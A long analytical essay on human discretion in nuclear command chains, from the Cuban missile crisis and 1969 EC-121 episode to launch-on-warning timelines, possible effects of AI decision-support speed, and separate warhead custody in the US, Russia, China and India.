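The evening before, Fidel Castro had gone to the Soviet headquarters at El Chico. He expected an American invasion and, according to RealClearHistory's *Major Who Flew Into Missile Crisis Unaware* (2022), demanded that the Soviets switch on their air defences and open fire. The generals did switch on their radars, and American eavesdroppers noticed. Station HYPO's *Without a Warning* (2016) describes a message sent at 2:43 a.m. Washington time reporting that the radars of three missile sites in western Cuba had been on for more than two hours. Strategic Air Command (SAC) still sent Anderson, but three other U-2 flights planned for that day never took off.

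The National Security Archive (2008), drawing on research by the journalist Michael Dobbs, explains why this flight alarmed the generals. Anderson flew over the area around the American naval base at Guantánamo, where a Soviet unit was moving nuclear cruise missiles to a launch position 15 miles from the base. Leonid Garbuz, the deputy commander of the Soviet forces, recalled arguing that the photographs must not reach the Pentagon. Stepan Grechko, who commanded the air defences, tried several times to reach their superior, General Issa Pliyev, but nobody could find him, and there was no time to consult Moscow. Grechko thought briefly and said, "Well, let's take responsibility ourselves," and a missile regiment fired twice.

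Garbuz recalled this long afterwards, but a document from the next morning supports his account of the motive. Ivanov and Malinovsky (1962), in *Memorandum from S. P. Ivanov and R. Malinovsky to N. S. Khrushchev*, told the Soviet leader that the regiment had fired to keep the photographs out of American hands. They did not mention who had made the decision.

It is less clear whether the generals broke an order. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of Plokhy's history, describes the shooting as against standing orders. In Garbuz's account, Pliyev had asked the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, more than once for permission to shoot down spy planes and had received no answer. Malinovsky's reaction fits Garbuz's account better. On 28 October, in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962), which uses code names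 for both men, he ordered Pliyev to dismantle the medium-range missiles and wrote that he had been "too hasty" because a peaceful agreement was emerging. He would probably have been harsher with a general who had defied a clear instruction. Later that day, Malinovsky referred to an order not to use the anti-aircraft missiles and told Pliyev to keep his fighters on the ground as well.

In Washington, the president's brother Robert Kennedy had met the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, on the evening of the 27th. *Dobrynin's Cable to the Soviet Foreign Ministry* reports Kennedy's warning that the president was under strong pressure to let American forces return fire, and that this would start a chain reaction that would be very hard to stop. The president held off without knowing whether Khrushchev had ordered the attack.

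### What Pliyev could do with his nuclear weapons

Besides the medium-range missiles that had started the crisis, Pliyev's forces had 98 nuclear warheads for short-range use: 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and 6 bombs for aircraft. As far as the National Security Archive (2013) can tell, his men could not physically launch the medium-range missiles without codes from Moscow, but they could fire the short-range weapons. American planners had photographed a Luna launcher but discounted the possibility that there were warheads for it on the island, so an invasion force would have landed without expecting them.

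Historians dispute whether Pliyev ever had permission to use these weapons on his own judgement. On 8 September the defence ministry drafted an order that allowed it if the Americans attacked and he could not contact Moscow, but Malinovsky never signed it. General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, said in 1992 that commanders had received the same permission orally before they left for Cuba. The article *Warsaw Pact* argues that Pliyev had no independent authority during the crisis and could not even order the release of warheads from their separate stores. Radchenko, writing in Engelsberg Ideas, also thinks Pliyev "probably" had none. The unsigned draft counts against Gribkov, because Malinovsky could have put the order into force by signing it. But an oral permission would have left no document, and several of the commanders supported Gribkov's account.

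Whatever Pliyev had been told before, Moscow's orders became stricter once the Americans had discovered the missiles. Late on 22 October, Malinovsky told him to prepare to repel a landing with all his forces except the medium-range missiles and "Beloborodov's cargo", meaning the nuclear warheads. On 27 October, Malinovsky "categorically" confirmed that Pliyev could not use nuclear weapons from missiles, rockets or aircraft without orders from Moscow. That telegram is timed at 16:30, and the regiment hit Anderson's U-2 at 18:20 Moscow time. If the telegram's time is also Moscow time, Malinovsky's order came almost two hours before the U-2 was hit, so it was not a response to the loss.

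The ban depended on obedience, since no code kept Pliyev's men from firing the short-range weapons. The National Security Archive concludes that the men would very probably have used them in a first salvo against a landing. Radchenko calls it an imaginative leap to draw that conclusion from an unsent draft. The U-2 shootdown is some evidence for the Archive's view, because generals at this headquarters acted alone when they could reach neither their commander nor Moscow. But the ban on nuclear use was explicit, whereas nobody seems to have clearly forbidden them to shoot down spy planes. Any army that plans to meet an invasion with short-range nuclear weapons, as Pakistan does, has to worry about how officers under attack would behave.

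Around 5 November, after the crisis had eased, Malinovsky told Pliyev to keep the short-range warheads in Cuba under his command. Moscow had planned to train Cubans to take over the weapons. Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's envoy, dropped the plan after weeks of talks convinced him that Moscow could not control Castro, and the warheads left on 1 December.

### American commanders in the same crisis

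While the Soviet generals were dealing with Anderson, another U-2 lost its way over the Arctic. Captain Charles Maultsby had flown from Alaska to the North Pole to collect radioactive dust from Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights kept him from navigating by the stars, and at about noon Washington time he strayed over Chukotka, in the Soviet far east. MiG fighters took off from two bases to intercept him. The Alaskan air defence command sent up two F-102 fighters carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles to guide him home and head off the MiGs.

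SAC could follow the chase by listening to Soviet air defence communications. Yet Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, did not hear that the plane was missing until 1:41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after it had entered Soviet airspace, according to the National Security Archive (2008), which again draws on Dobbs's research. He told Kennedy four minutes later. At 2 p.m. the Pentagon told the White House that American fighters had gone up too. Maultsby ran out of fuel, glided for most of an hour and landed safely. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that his forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step".

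During the crisis, nuclear-armed planes flew towards Soviet fighters without the president's knowledge. This could happen without anyone being reckless, because the officers in Alaska were trying to rescue a lost pilot and the fighters they sent routinely carried nuclear missiles at the time.

It is less clear whether General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, raised the danger himself. His forces went to DEFCON 2, one step short of war. Burr, in *Declassified SAC History Recounts Nuclear and Intelligence Operations during Cuban Missile Crisis*, reports that by 24 October SAC had 1,436 bombers, 145 missiles and about 2,900 nuclear weapons ready, with 65 armed bombers in the air at any moment. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Six Close Calls During the Cuban Missile Crisis* attributes the move to DEFCON 2 to the commanders of SAC and the air defence forces, acting without presidential approval.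 The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* attributes it to the Kennedy administration, as does Raymond Garthoff, a State Department official at the time and later a historian of the crisis. In Garthoff's account, Power's own contribution was to speak to his commanders about the alert over an uncoded channel, where the Soviets could hear him.

Scott Sagan, who studied the American alerts in detail, judges that message more favourably than most do. Power gave his commanders sensible advice, telling them to use calm judgement and to contact headquarters if they were unsure what to do. But he also made a diplomatic decision that nobody had asked him to make, by advertising the readiness of the whole bomber and missile force while Kennedy was trying to control every signal he sent to Moscow.

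According to Mindling's summary of Sagan's account, the Joint Chiefs let General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander, choose whether to raise his forces in Europe to DEFCON 3. He discussed it with the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, and decided not to. General Truman Landon, who commanded the US Air Force in Europe, got permission through Air Force channels and went to DEFCON 3 without Norstad's knowledge.

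Landon's own headquarters gave a different account. U.S. Air Forces in Europe's *Chronology of USAFE Response to the Cuban Crisis* (1962), compiled that December, reports that he ordered a "discreet increase" in combat capability on 23 October with the agreement of Norstad's American command, citing a telegram from each headquarters. The measures were to be gradual and unobtrusive, but 92 aircraft returned from a training centre to bases in Britain, and the number of interceptors on short alert doubled.

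A headquarters has reason to present its commander as obedient, but judging by the telegrams, Norstad probably knew something. Perhaps he approved quiet preparations without realising that they amounted to the alert he had declined. The chronology also shows that Landon ordered a review of combat readiness as early as 17 October, and on the 19th warned his superiors that messages between other commands implied some action over Cuba. Apart from the news and speculation, he learned what was happening only at a meeting on the 22nd. Norstad then ordered several precautions, most of which Landon had already taken, and banned anything provocative.

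### Eisenhower's advance permission

These commanders moved their forces and changed how ready they were. Eisenhower's predelegation had gone further by letting some commanders use nuclear weapons without asking. He worried that a surprise attack might kill the president or cut his communications within minutes, and that an air defence officer who waited for an answer might let through the bombers he was supposed to stop. If Eisenhower had not predelegated this authority, the Soviet Union could have hoped to disarm the United States by destroying Washington.

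Eisenhower worried that this might lead somebody down the chain to do something foolish. Even within the limits he set, a commander had to judge whether an attack was major and whether there was time to call. If MiGs had chased Maultsby into Alaska, for example, officers there might have believed that the air defence permission let them fire a nuclear weapon at the MiGs.

Kennedy inherited these arrangements and seems not to have known all of them. According to *61 Years Ago Today*, an article on an anti-war blog, he assumed while preparing his speech on the missiles in Cuba that American missiles in Turkey and Italy could be fired only on his specific order. He then found that local commanders had standing orders to fire them if the Soviets attacked, and he met resistance when he asked to change this. If the story is right, Kennedy and Khrushchev were both trying to take back discretion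 from their own officers during the same few days.

### The cases nobody hears about

Petrov and Arkhipov became famous because no war followed. If Savitsky had fired his torpedo, Arkhipov might be remembered as an officer who failed to prevent a war, or no one might have survived to record it. A list of officers who held back leaves out everyone who didn't, so we can't tell from it whether such officers hold back 90% or 99% of the time. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 suggests that fatal mistakes are rare, without showing how much of this is due to officers in the middle of the chain rather than to cautious leaders or a small number of real opportunities for such mistakes.

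Historians can also easily miss dangerous acts that didn't end in disaster. Forty-six years after Maultsby's flight, the Air Force had not published the results of its investigation, and the official history of his unit called the mission "100 per cent successful". Many records of American alerts became public only in 2021, when the National Security Archive published *Alerts, Crises, and DEFCONs*. Officers who took needless risks also have little reason to give interviews about them.

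Quiet restraint goes unrecorded too, as with the American duty officers who dismissed doubtful detections in 1979 and 1980 as part of an ordinary shift. With cases missing on both sides, nobody can calculate a rate from the surviving stories. Encounters with conventional weapons are a somewhat better guide, because people survive the bad outcomes and record them. They make local discretion look less safe. In April 1983, American naval aircraft flew over Soviet military sites in the Kuril Islands, and Moscow dismissed air defence officers who had failed to respond. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, no Soviet colonel then wanted to be the next to hold back. That September, Soviet air defences shot down the Korean airliner. By contrast, Pliyev received only a mild telegram after his headquarters destroyed an American plane during a nuclear crisis.

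### A power to stop and a power to start

Discretion can mean the power to withhold a nuclear strike or the power to begin one, and the risks of each grow differently as more people hold it. Suppose ten commanders can each start a nuclear war alone, each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so wrongly in a crisis, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent. If a launch instead needs two particular commanders to agree, the chance that both make the mistake is 0.01², or 0.01 per cent.

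Vetoes can also block valid orders. If each of ten people can block a launch, and each has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly refusing a valid order, the order fails 9.6 per cent of the time. This is the always/never dilemma again. But a leader whose order is wrongly blocked may still find another crew or repeat the order, and a country with surviving submarines can retaliate later, whereas nobody can recall a missile fired by mistake.

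A design can let crews refuse to launch without letting them launch on their own, because a launch needs several things at once and one missing piece is enough to prevent it. Pliyev's crews in Cuba could have refused to fire the medium-range missiles, but they could not have fired them without Moscow's codes. The same men could have either refused to fire the short-range weapons or fired them on their own, and only an order prevented them from firing.

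A veto also fails if a commander can get around it. Norstad's refusal to raise the alert had little effect if Landon could get permission from the Air Force instead. Rules also have to cover what a commander may do when nobody answers. The unsigned draft of 8 September and Eisenhower's instructions both allowed a commander who was cut off to fire, while the telegram of 27 October required him to wait. Grechko had no such rule for the U-2, and when he could not reach Pliyev, he treated the silence as permission.

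## Does slowness in the human chain make nuclear war less likely?

Grechko fired on the U-2 without asking Moscow because he thought there was no time. Officers who recognised a mistake had at least a little time. The American posts took six to eight minutes to dismiss the alarm of November 1979, and a blocked hatch on B-59 may have given Arkhipov a few seconds. These delays arose because people need time to read a screen, find a telephone and persuade a colleague, and nobody planned them as a safeguard.

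Military planners have worked to shorten such delays since the start of the nuclear age. In the late 1940s, as Knight-Boyle recounts, SAC expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war. By 1957 it needed two hours, and the Minuteman missile later cut this to minutes. Bombers could turn back after take-off, but missiles can't. According to a study from the end of the Eisenhower years, described by the National Security Archive (2019), it was doubtful that American doctrine would ever allow commanders to fire missiles they could not recall "solely on the basis of information received from a warning system", but presidents have had that option since the 1970s.

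### How the minutes divide

A missile fired from the other side of the world reaches the United States in about 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in about 15. To launch on warning, a president must decide well before the warheads arrive, because the silo missiles need time to get clear of their fields. According to a 1975 RAND report in the National Security Archive's collection, Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. Recent estimates are one minute to send the order and two for the crews to fire, which would leave four of the seven for the missiles to climb.

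| Step | Land-based attack | Submarine attack | Source | What people can learn meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 min | 15 min | Blair | Sets the limit for everything below |
| Satellite detection | Almost at once | Almost at once | Knight-Boyle | Number of launches and where they came from |
| First assessment | Up to 3 min | Up to 3 min | Blair | Sensor faults, implausible numbers, disagreement between posts |
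| Radar detection | About 10 min after launch | Depends on launch point | Knight-Boyle | Whether any missiles exist |
| Briefing | 30 seconds at the shortest | 30 seconds at the shortest | Blair | Advisers' doubts, if they are on the call |
| Sending the order | 1 min | 1 min | Knight-Boyle | Almost nothing |
| Silo crews' work | 2 min | 2 min | Knight-Boyle | Whether the codes match |

If detection takes one minute, assessment three, the briefing half a minute and the launch seven, 18.5 minutes remain in an attack by land-based missiles and 3.5 in an attack by submarine-launched missiles. In that time, officers must find the president and connect the advisers, and the president must decide.

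Estimates of the time the president would have to decide are much lower than 18.5 minutes. The Congressional Research Service reports that analysts expect less than ten minutes, and Blair gives six or less in some high-threat situations. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best, even with a 30-minute missile flight. The estimates differ partly because nobody knows how long it would take to reach the president and rule out a false alarm. Lewis subtracts the time spent confirming an attack from the president's time, but warning officers are most likely to discover a mistake during that confirmation.

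The radars matter most because they can check the satellites' warning. In a land-based attack, the president could wait until about the 23rd minute to decide, and the radars should detect the missiles around the tenth. If they detect nothing, the satellites are probably wrong. But Knight-Boyle warns that a president under this pressure may order a launch before the radars can report. In a submarine attack, the president has to decide by about the eighth minute, which leaves little time to discuss the radar data even if the radars detect the missile early.

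Delay is less useful after the order has gone out, because the silo crews learn nothing new and an order to stop would almost certainly reach them too late. Submarines take longer to fire (about 12 minutes according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, 15 according to Knight-Boyle), so a cancellation is somewhat more likely to arrive in time. Bombers need about eight hours to reach their targets.

In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) consider a massive American launch on a false alarm extremely unlikely. They point out that a president can always wait, since the submarines would survive an attack, and that officers recognized every past false warning as false before a president had to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. This is a good argument against treating the deadline as absolute.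 But the officers needed time to recognize those warnings as false, so their record can't show that the chain would do as well with less time.

### Letters that took half a day

During the Cuban missile crisis, the slowest link was between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Official messages typically took six hours to deliver, according to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*, and *Time* magazine reported that some exchanges took seven. Washington needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode the 3,000-word letter in which Khrushchev first proposed a settlement, and another message from him arrived before the Americans had answered that letter. Both sides sometimes passed messages through television correspondents, who were quicker than diplomats.

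During the Cuban missile crisis, the slow delivery of letters between Kennedy and Khrushchev gave each leader time to think before he replied, but their armed forces kept operating while the letters travelled. On 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile killed the American U-2 pilot Rudolf Anderson, and American destroyers cornered the Soviet submarine B-59. The sooner Kennedy received a letter offering a way out, the more useful it was to him.

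The following day, when Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, Moscow sent the message through diplomatic channels and also broadcast it in Russian on Radio Moscow, hoping that the Americans were listening. According to the CIA, its monitoring service translated the broadcast and sent it to the White House before the official text arrived. Without the broadcast, American commanders might have spent more hours preparing to attack missiles that Khrushchev had already agreed to withdraw.

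The next year, the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. It was to be a teletype rather than a telephone because, as Time reported, Kennedy feared that a few heated words might lead to war. Transmission would no longer take hours, but writing and reading a message would still take minutes.

Delay makes war less likely when it holds up an irreversible action, such as a launch, but more likely when it holds up a concession, a correction or an order to stop, and slow communications delay all of these.

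### The order said to have waited until morning

On 15 April 1969, North Korean fighter jets shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance plane over the Sea of Japan, killing all 31 people aboard. According to a popular story, a drunk President Nixon ordered a nuclear strike in response, and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, persuaded the Joint Chiefs of Staff to do nothing until Nixon sobered up.

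Snopes' *Did Richard Nixon order Nuclear Strike On North Korea While Drunk?* traces the story to George Carver, a CIA specialist on Vietnam, whom two journalists quoted in a 2000 book. Carver had died in 1994, and Snopes found nobody else who could confirm that Nixon gave such an order or that anyone delayed it.

Bruce Charles, a former fighter pilot, has told a story that might fit. In KPBS's *Nixon Considered Nuclear Option Against N. Korea* (2010), he recalled being on nuclear alert in South Korea with a bomb of about 330 kilotons. He said that early that afternoon his colonel showed him a message to prepare to strike his target, a North Korean airstrip, and that the order to stand down came around dusk. The EC-121 went down just before midnight Washington time, and dusk in Korea was about 5 a.m. in Washington, so the timing fits an order given and withdrawn overnight in Washington. But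 nobody has confirmed Charles's account either, and he describes only an order to prepare, which his commanders could have sent as a precaution.

The surviving papers suggest that the nuclear order Carver described was never given. *How Do You Solve A Problem Like Korea?* (Wampler, 2010) includes the options paper for an emergency meeting on 16 April, and every military option in that paper was explicitly non-nuclear. The Pentagon drew up FREEDOM DROP, its plan for limited nuclear strikes on North Korea, only later. Morton Halperin, who was on the National Security Council staff at the time, told KPBS that he knew of no nuclear strike under consideration. A spoken order on the first night might have left no written record, but Carver's word is the only evidence for one.

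There is better evidence for a different delay. Halperin believes Nixon had decided to bomb the fighters' air base with conventional weapons and ordered an aircraft carrier to move within range. The carriers needed 48 to 72 hours to be ready, according to a memorandum in Wampler's collection. Two days after the shootdown, Nixon gave a press conference that many in Congress took as a sign he would not retaliate. They praised his restraint, and he then decided against a strike. If Halperin is right, the ships' slowness gave Nixon time to change his mind.

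Even if Carver's story is true, it describes advisers who chose to delay an order, and they could do so because the North Korean airfields would still be there the next morning. Officers who believed that missiles were heading for American silos would find it much harder to wait.

### Tight coupling

*Normal Accidents* (1984), by the American sociologist Charles Perrow, helps explain why unplanned delay can matter so much. Perrow wrote it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He called a system tightly coupled if its steps follow one another quickly and in a fixed order, with little slack and usually only one way to reach the goal. A fault in such a system spreads before anyone understands it. A loosely coupled system can wait, change the order of its steps or use substitutes.

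Perrow thought serious accidents were eventually unavoidable in systems that are both tightly coupled and so complex that their parts affect one another in ways the operators don't expect. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can postpone an exam. Designers of a tightly coupled system have to build in buffers beforehand, he observed, while people in a loosely coupled one often find them by luck. The slow carriers of 1969 were a buffer found by luck. Speeding up a chain removes such buffers without anyone having to decide to, because they aren't in any plan.

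The American launch chain leaves the most room for reconsideration early on, when officers can phone one another, and the least once the president has given the order. But automatic responses can reduce that room early on too. In June 1980, for example, an officer called a conference to end a false alarm, and this triggered the takeoff of a command aircraft.

Saltini and colleagues describe the American systems for warning, decision support and targeting as "interdependent and tightly coupled", and see this as a reason AI could improve several at once. In their example, the targeting software quickly re-ranks its targets after a launch is detected. Perrow's theory suggests that a false detection would pass through the same systems just as quickly.

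The theory doesn't predict how often accidents will happen, and slack has its own risks. Chambers and colleagues also count it as a miscalculation if a president acts too late to stop further nuclear strikes. An enemy who expects the chain to be slow may also be more tempted to attack.

### Where the time saved by AI would go

American commanders want AI in the nuclear command system largely because it is fast. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, said he would rather ask a president for "a couple of minutes" to prepare options than a couple of hours. He added that machines must never make the decision. Chambers and colleagues hope that leaders could use the minutes saved by better warning to consult advisers and weigh options.

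AI might also expose false alarms sooner. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. The paper also describes proposals to compare a suspected launch's heat signature with those of earlier launches, or to look for signs of a broken sensor. If these methods work, officers could rule out some faults almost immediately.

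Flight time still limits how long the president has. Chambers and colleagues calculate that even perfect detection would add only seconds or minutes. If AI cut the three-minute assessment to 30 seconds, the time left for the president to confer in a submarine attack would grow from 3.5 minutes to 6, a large gain. In a land-based attack it would grow from 18.5 minutes to 21, but the president would still have to wait until about the tenth minute for independent evidence from radar, because software cannot bring a missile into radar range any sooner.

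New weapons could use up the gain. Existing warning systems are poorly suited to tracking cruise missiles and hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre at high speed, so the warning might come later. *Depressed trajectory SLBMs* (Gronlund and Wright, 1992) found that submarine missiles flown on unusually low paths could arrive in about the time it takes to launch a land-based missile. But the CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to use such paths and might instead move some submarines closer, which would save less time.

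Commanders might also use the time saved by a faster assessment to learn more before calling the president, which would leave him the same few minutes. They could also drop checks. Cotton's "couple of hours" is the time it takes to prepare a new strike plan, which, according to Knight-Boyle, includes a review by lawyers and planners at STRATCOM, the defence secretary's office and the Joint Staff. If the whole process took two minutes, those people could probably do no more than glance at the result.

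Earlier improvements in warning are not encouraging. In the early 1960s, new radars gave the United States about 15 minutes' notice of a missile attack, and the satellites of the early 1970s roughly doubled that. According to the National Security Archive, launch on warning then became a growing part of policy discussion and missile crew training. Blair recalled practising it a hundred times between 1972 and 1974. In 1979 Odom argued for removing the option from the war plan because the warning systems were "just not good enough", but his superiors disregarded his advice.

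The satellites were only part of the cause, because planners already wanted to fire quickly and better warning made it more practical. In 1961, Defence Secretary McNamara had told a senator that 15 minutes was enough to assess a warning, confer with the president and launch the alert bombers and some missiles. The same could happen with AI. Saltini and colleagues report that STRATCOM values it partly for quicker decisions, which is a different aim from longer deliberation.

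Recent evidence also comes from conventional war. Agahi writes that AI greatly shortened how long the US military took to find targets in the 2026 war against Iran. She cites the strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of what can happen when nobody adequately verifies the intelligence behind an assessment. If she is right, the military did not use the time it saved to check that target.

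Table-top exercises could test how an AI tool changes nuclear decisions. Chambers and colleagues tested their proposals in two such exercises. Researchers could give the same alarms, some of them false, to teams with and without the tool. They would record when the person playing the president joined the call, how long he took to decide, how many officers with separate data had spoken by then, and whether the radars had reported. If the tool led to more deliberation, the president would take longer to decide after joining, and as many officers would have spoken as without the tool. If the call merely started later, he would take the same time to decide. If the tool removed cross-checks, he would hear fewer independent opinions, and the team would probably believe more false alarms.

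Written rules would also be evidence. Congress could ask whether the three-minute limit for a first assessment has shrunk since the new tools arrived, whether a new strike plan still needs a lawyer's approval, and how many people work each shift.

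## Does storing warheads apart from missiles add a human check?

Storing warheads in a depot away from the missiles is called separate custody. A strike then takes hours to prepare, even if faster work by warning officers and their software saves the president minutes. The depot often belongs to a different organisation from the one that fires the missiles.

Suppose the leader of a country that stores its warheads apart from its missiles orders a strike. The custodians at the depot check the order and open the store. A convoy or train carries the warheads to the missile base, where technicians fit them to the missiles and test the connections. Only then can a launch crew carry out the order. Unlike a silo crew, the custodians have time to telephone the capital and ask what is going on. If the order followed a false alarm, everyone would probably know it before the warheads reached the base,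 because no enemy missiles would have landed.

Separate custody also stops either group from acting alone, since the crews have no warheads and the custodians have no missiles. A permissive action link similarly prevents a crew from arming a warhead without a code, but the code can reach them in seconds. Moving warheads to the missiles takes longer, and foreign satellites may detect it. A rival that sees no such movement has some reason to think that no attack is coming.

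How much judgement the custodians add depends on who they are. If they serve under the same general as the launch crews, they will slow down his order but may be no more likely than the crews to question it.

### American civilians and a Russian directorate

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put US nuclear weapons under a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, while the armed forces had the bombers. Early bombs had a removable nuclear core, so the commission could keep the core even when the Air Force had the rest of the bomb. In 1948 the military asked for custody of the weapons, and President Truman refused because he didn't want a lieutenant colonel deciding when to drop an atomic bomb.

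Civilian custody ended in stages. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman transferred nine nuclear cores to the Air Force. Eisenhower moved many more weapons to military bases because a surprise attack might come before civilians could hand them over. From the late 1950s, new weapons came with the core sealed inside, so civilians could no longer hold the cores back. By 1967, the armed forces had nearly all the finished weapons.

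The 12th Main Directorate of Russia's defence ministry stores, maintains and transports the country's warheads. Moscow has long said that its non-strategic warheads, which arm shorter-range weapons, are in central storage. If so, a regional commander would have to get one from the directorate before using it. The head of US Strategic Command told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, including 2,600 for strategic forces, which leaves about 2,000 non-strategic ones. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts Russia's total closer to 4,400.

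The directorate could stop a disobedient missile commander. It would be a much weaker check on the defence minister, to whom it reports. It also could not block an order to launch the strategic missiles on alert, because they already carry their warheads.

### Three countries that still rely on it

China, India and Pakistan have traditionally kept most or all of their warheads off their missiles in peacetime. The totals below and the number of Chinese warheads on missiles are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for January 2026. The Wire's *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime* gives the Indian number from SIPRI's table. The descriptions of who keeps the warheads are less certain than they appear in the table below, especially for India and Pakistan.

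| Country | Warheads | Possibly on missiles in peacetime | Probable custodians | Who operates the missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 620 | Up to 34 | Storage units of the Rocket Force, under the Central Military Commission | Missile brigades of the Rocket Force |
| India | 190 | 12 | Government nuclear and defence scientists | Armed forces |
| Pakistan | 170 | None reported | Strategic Plans Division, led by the military | Armed forces |

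### China's depots

The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands China's armed forces, controls the warheads. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes a hardened central depot in the Qinling mountains and smaller regional stores. Each regional missile base has a unit that looks after its warheads, and logistics regiments may take them to the brigades by road and rail. For most brigades, technicians at the base would probably attach the warheads to the missiles, but at China's three new silo fields the brigade's own personnel would probably do it.

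The Rocket Force runs both the central depot and the brigades, so the warheads' custodians belong to the same service as the people who would launch the missiles. The main check is therefore higher up. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Unknowns About China's Nuclear Modernization Program*, the Central Military Commission and the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership, must both agree before anyone puts nuclear weapons on alert or launches them. But Xi Jinping leads both bodies, so requiring the second to agree may add little.

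Kristensen and colleagues list six stages from everyday readiness to a launch. The missile bases first speed up their preparations, then go to maximum readiness. Next, designated base commanders receive authority to launch once a formal order arrives. A preparatory order then sends mobile launchers to their sites and readies silo crews, and the formal order comes last. The commission would release warheads when the country came under nuclear threat, so that the brigades could go on alert. The slow part of the process would therefore happen early in a crisis, possibly days before anyone had to decide whether to fire.

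The number of Chinese warheads still in storage is becoming harder to determine. The Pentagon has indicated that a few mobile battalions may put warheads on their missiles during peacetime exercises, and American officials have said privately that submarines on patrol may carry them. Kristensen and Korda based their figure of up to 34 partly on these reports. Their more recent work with colleagues calls the exercises with warheads possible but uncertain and says the submarine claim is unconfirmed. They also doubt that Xi would willingly hand warheads to the armed forces in peacetime, given how many senior officers he has purged. In July 2023 he replaced the Rocket Force's two top leaders with men from the navy and the air force.

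Keeping warheads apart from missiles is hardest on submarines, because no convoy can deliver warheads to a boat at sea. China has six missile submarines with 12 launch tubes each. They can retaliate from sea only if they carry warheads, which makes their crews the custodians. In July 2025, Chinese state television showed a sailor on one of these boats saying that his unit would fire "without hesitation" if ordered. The Pentagon describes the patrols as near-continuous, but satellite images on 8 March 2026 showed all six submarines in port or at the shipyard.

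### China's move towards launch on warning

China's new silos could change the separate storage of warheads much more, because a silo missile is useless if its warhead is still in a depot when an attack begins. Since 2020 China has built 320 silos for solid-fuel missiles, which can launch quickly, in three fields in its northern deserts, and it is adding 30 for its older liquid-fuel missiles.

The Pentagon thinks China intends to adopt launch on warning, which Chinese writings call "early warning counterstrike". *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026) summarises the latest assessment, from December 2025. Chinese satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and a command centre receives the alert within three or four minutes. Large ground radars can probably confirm the alert later. If the missile took 30 minutes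 to arrive, China would have about 26 minutes left to assess the warning, decide and launch. That might be enough if the warheads were already on the missiles, but not if they had to be brought from storage in the Qinling mountains.

China also seems to be practising fast launches. In a November 2021 exercise, a battalion learned that an enemy missile would kill its troops in five minutes. Its commander would normally have moved them away, but he ordered them to launch on the spot. The Chinese report of the exercise did not specify whether the battalion had nuclear or conventional missiles.

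Kristensen and colleagues doubt that all this proves a change of posture. China may want to launch quickly after an attack has landed, and its early-warning network could also serve a future missile defence system. For decades China has had missiles in silos that it would arm in a crisis and try to launch before an attack destroyed them. In *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, Cheng (2025) thinks China is probably adopting early warning counterstrike, but leaves open how much authority it will delegate and how thoroughly it will verify a warning.

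The evidence is fairly strong that China is building the means to launch on warning, but much weaker that the warheads are already in the silos. The Pentagon's December report estimated that China had loaded more than 100 silos with missiles, but a missile can sit in a silo without a warhead. Kristensen and colleagues could match the Pentagon's total of more than 600 Chinese warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos, and those warheads may still be in storage.

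The same researchers searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading of missiles at any of the three fields. Either the Pentagon is wrong or China loaded about a hundred missiles in open desert without it showing in those images. The second possibility would suggest that outsiders can't easily see when a country arms its missiles, because a warhead is much smaller than a missile and harder to spot. Government satellites and spies may detect more, but the public can't verify what they find.

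China could also compromise by keeping warheads close to the silos and fitting them only in a crisis. It has built underground installations at the Hami field, and workers were still tunnelling at Yumen in March 2026. Kristensen and colleagues think these tunnels could store warheads. Custodians would still have to release the warheads, but the journey to the silos would be much shorter. Outside a crisis, a false alarm could not lead to a launch from these silos. In a crisis, with the warheads fitted, China would depend on its warning officers much as the United States does.

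Such a posture would also make China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first depend on its sensors. If China fired at a real attack before the warheads landed, it could argue that the enemy had gone first, but if the alarm was false, China would have started the nuclear war.

Governments can remove this check without AI. China could end separate custody simply by leaving warheads on its missiles, and still keep a promise that a human will make every launch decision.

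### India

India divides the work among more organisations. According to most outside accounts, the Department of Atomic Energy keeps the nuclear cores, the government's defence research organisation keeps the rest of each warhead, and the armed forces operate the missiles and aircraft. Only a political council under the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. Before a strike, scientists would have to assemble the warheads and hand them to the military.

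If this description is right, the Indian check is stronger than the Chinese one, because a general who wanted to fire without permission would need help from scientists who do not report to him. But India publishes very little about its procedures, and the usual description fits its old force of aircraft and simple missiles better than its new one.

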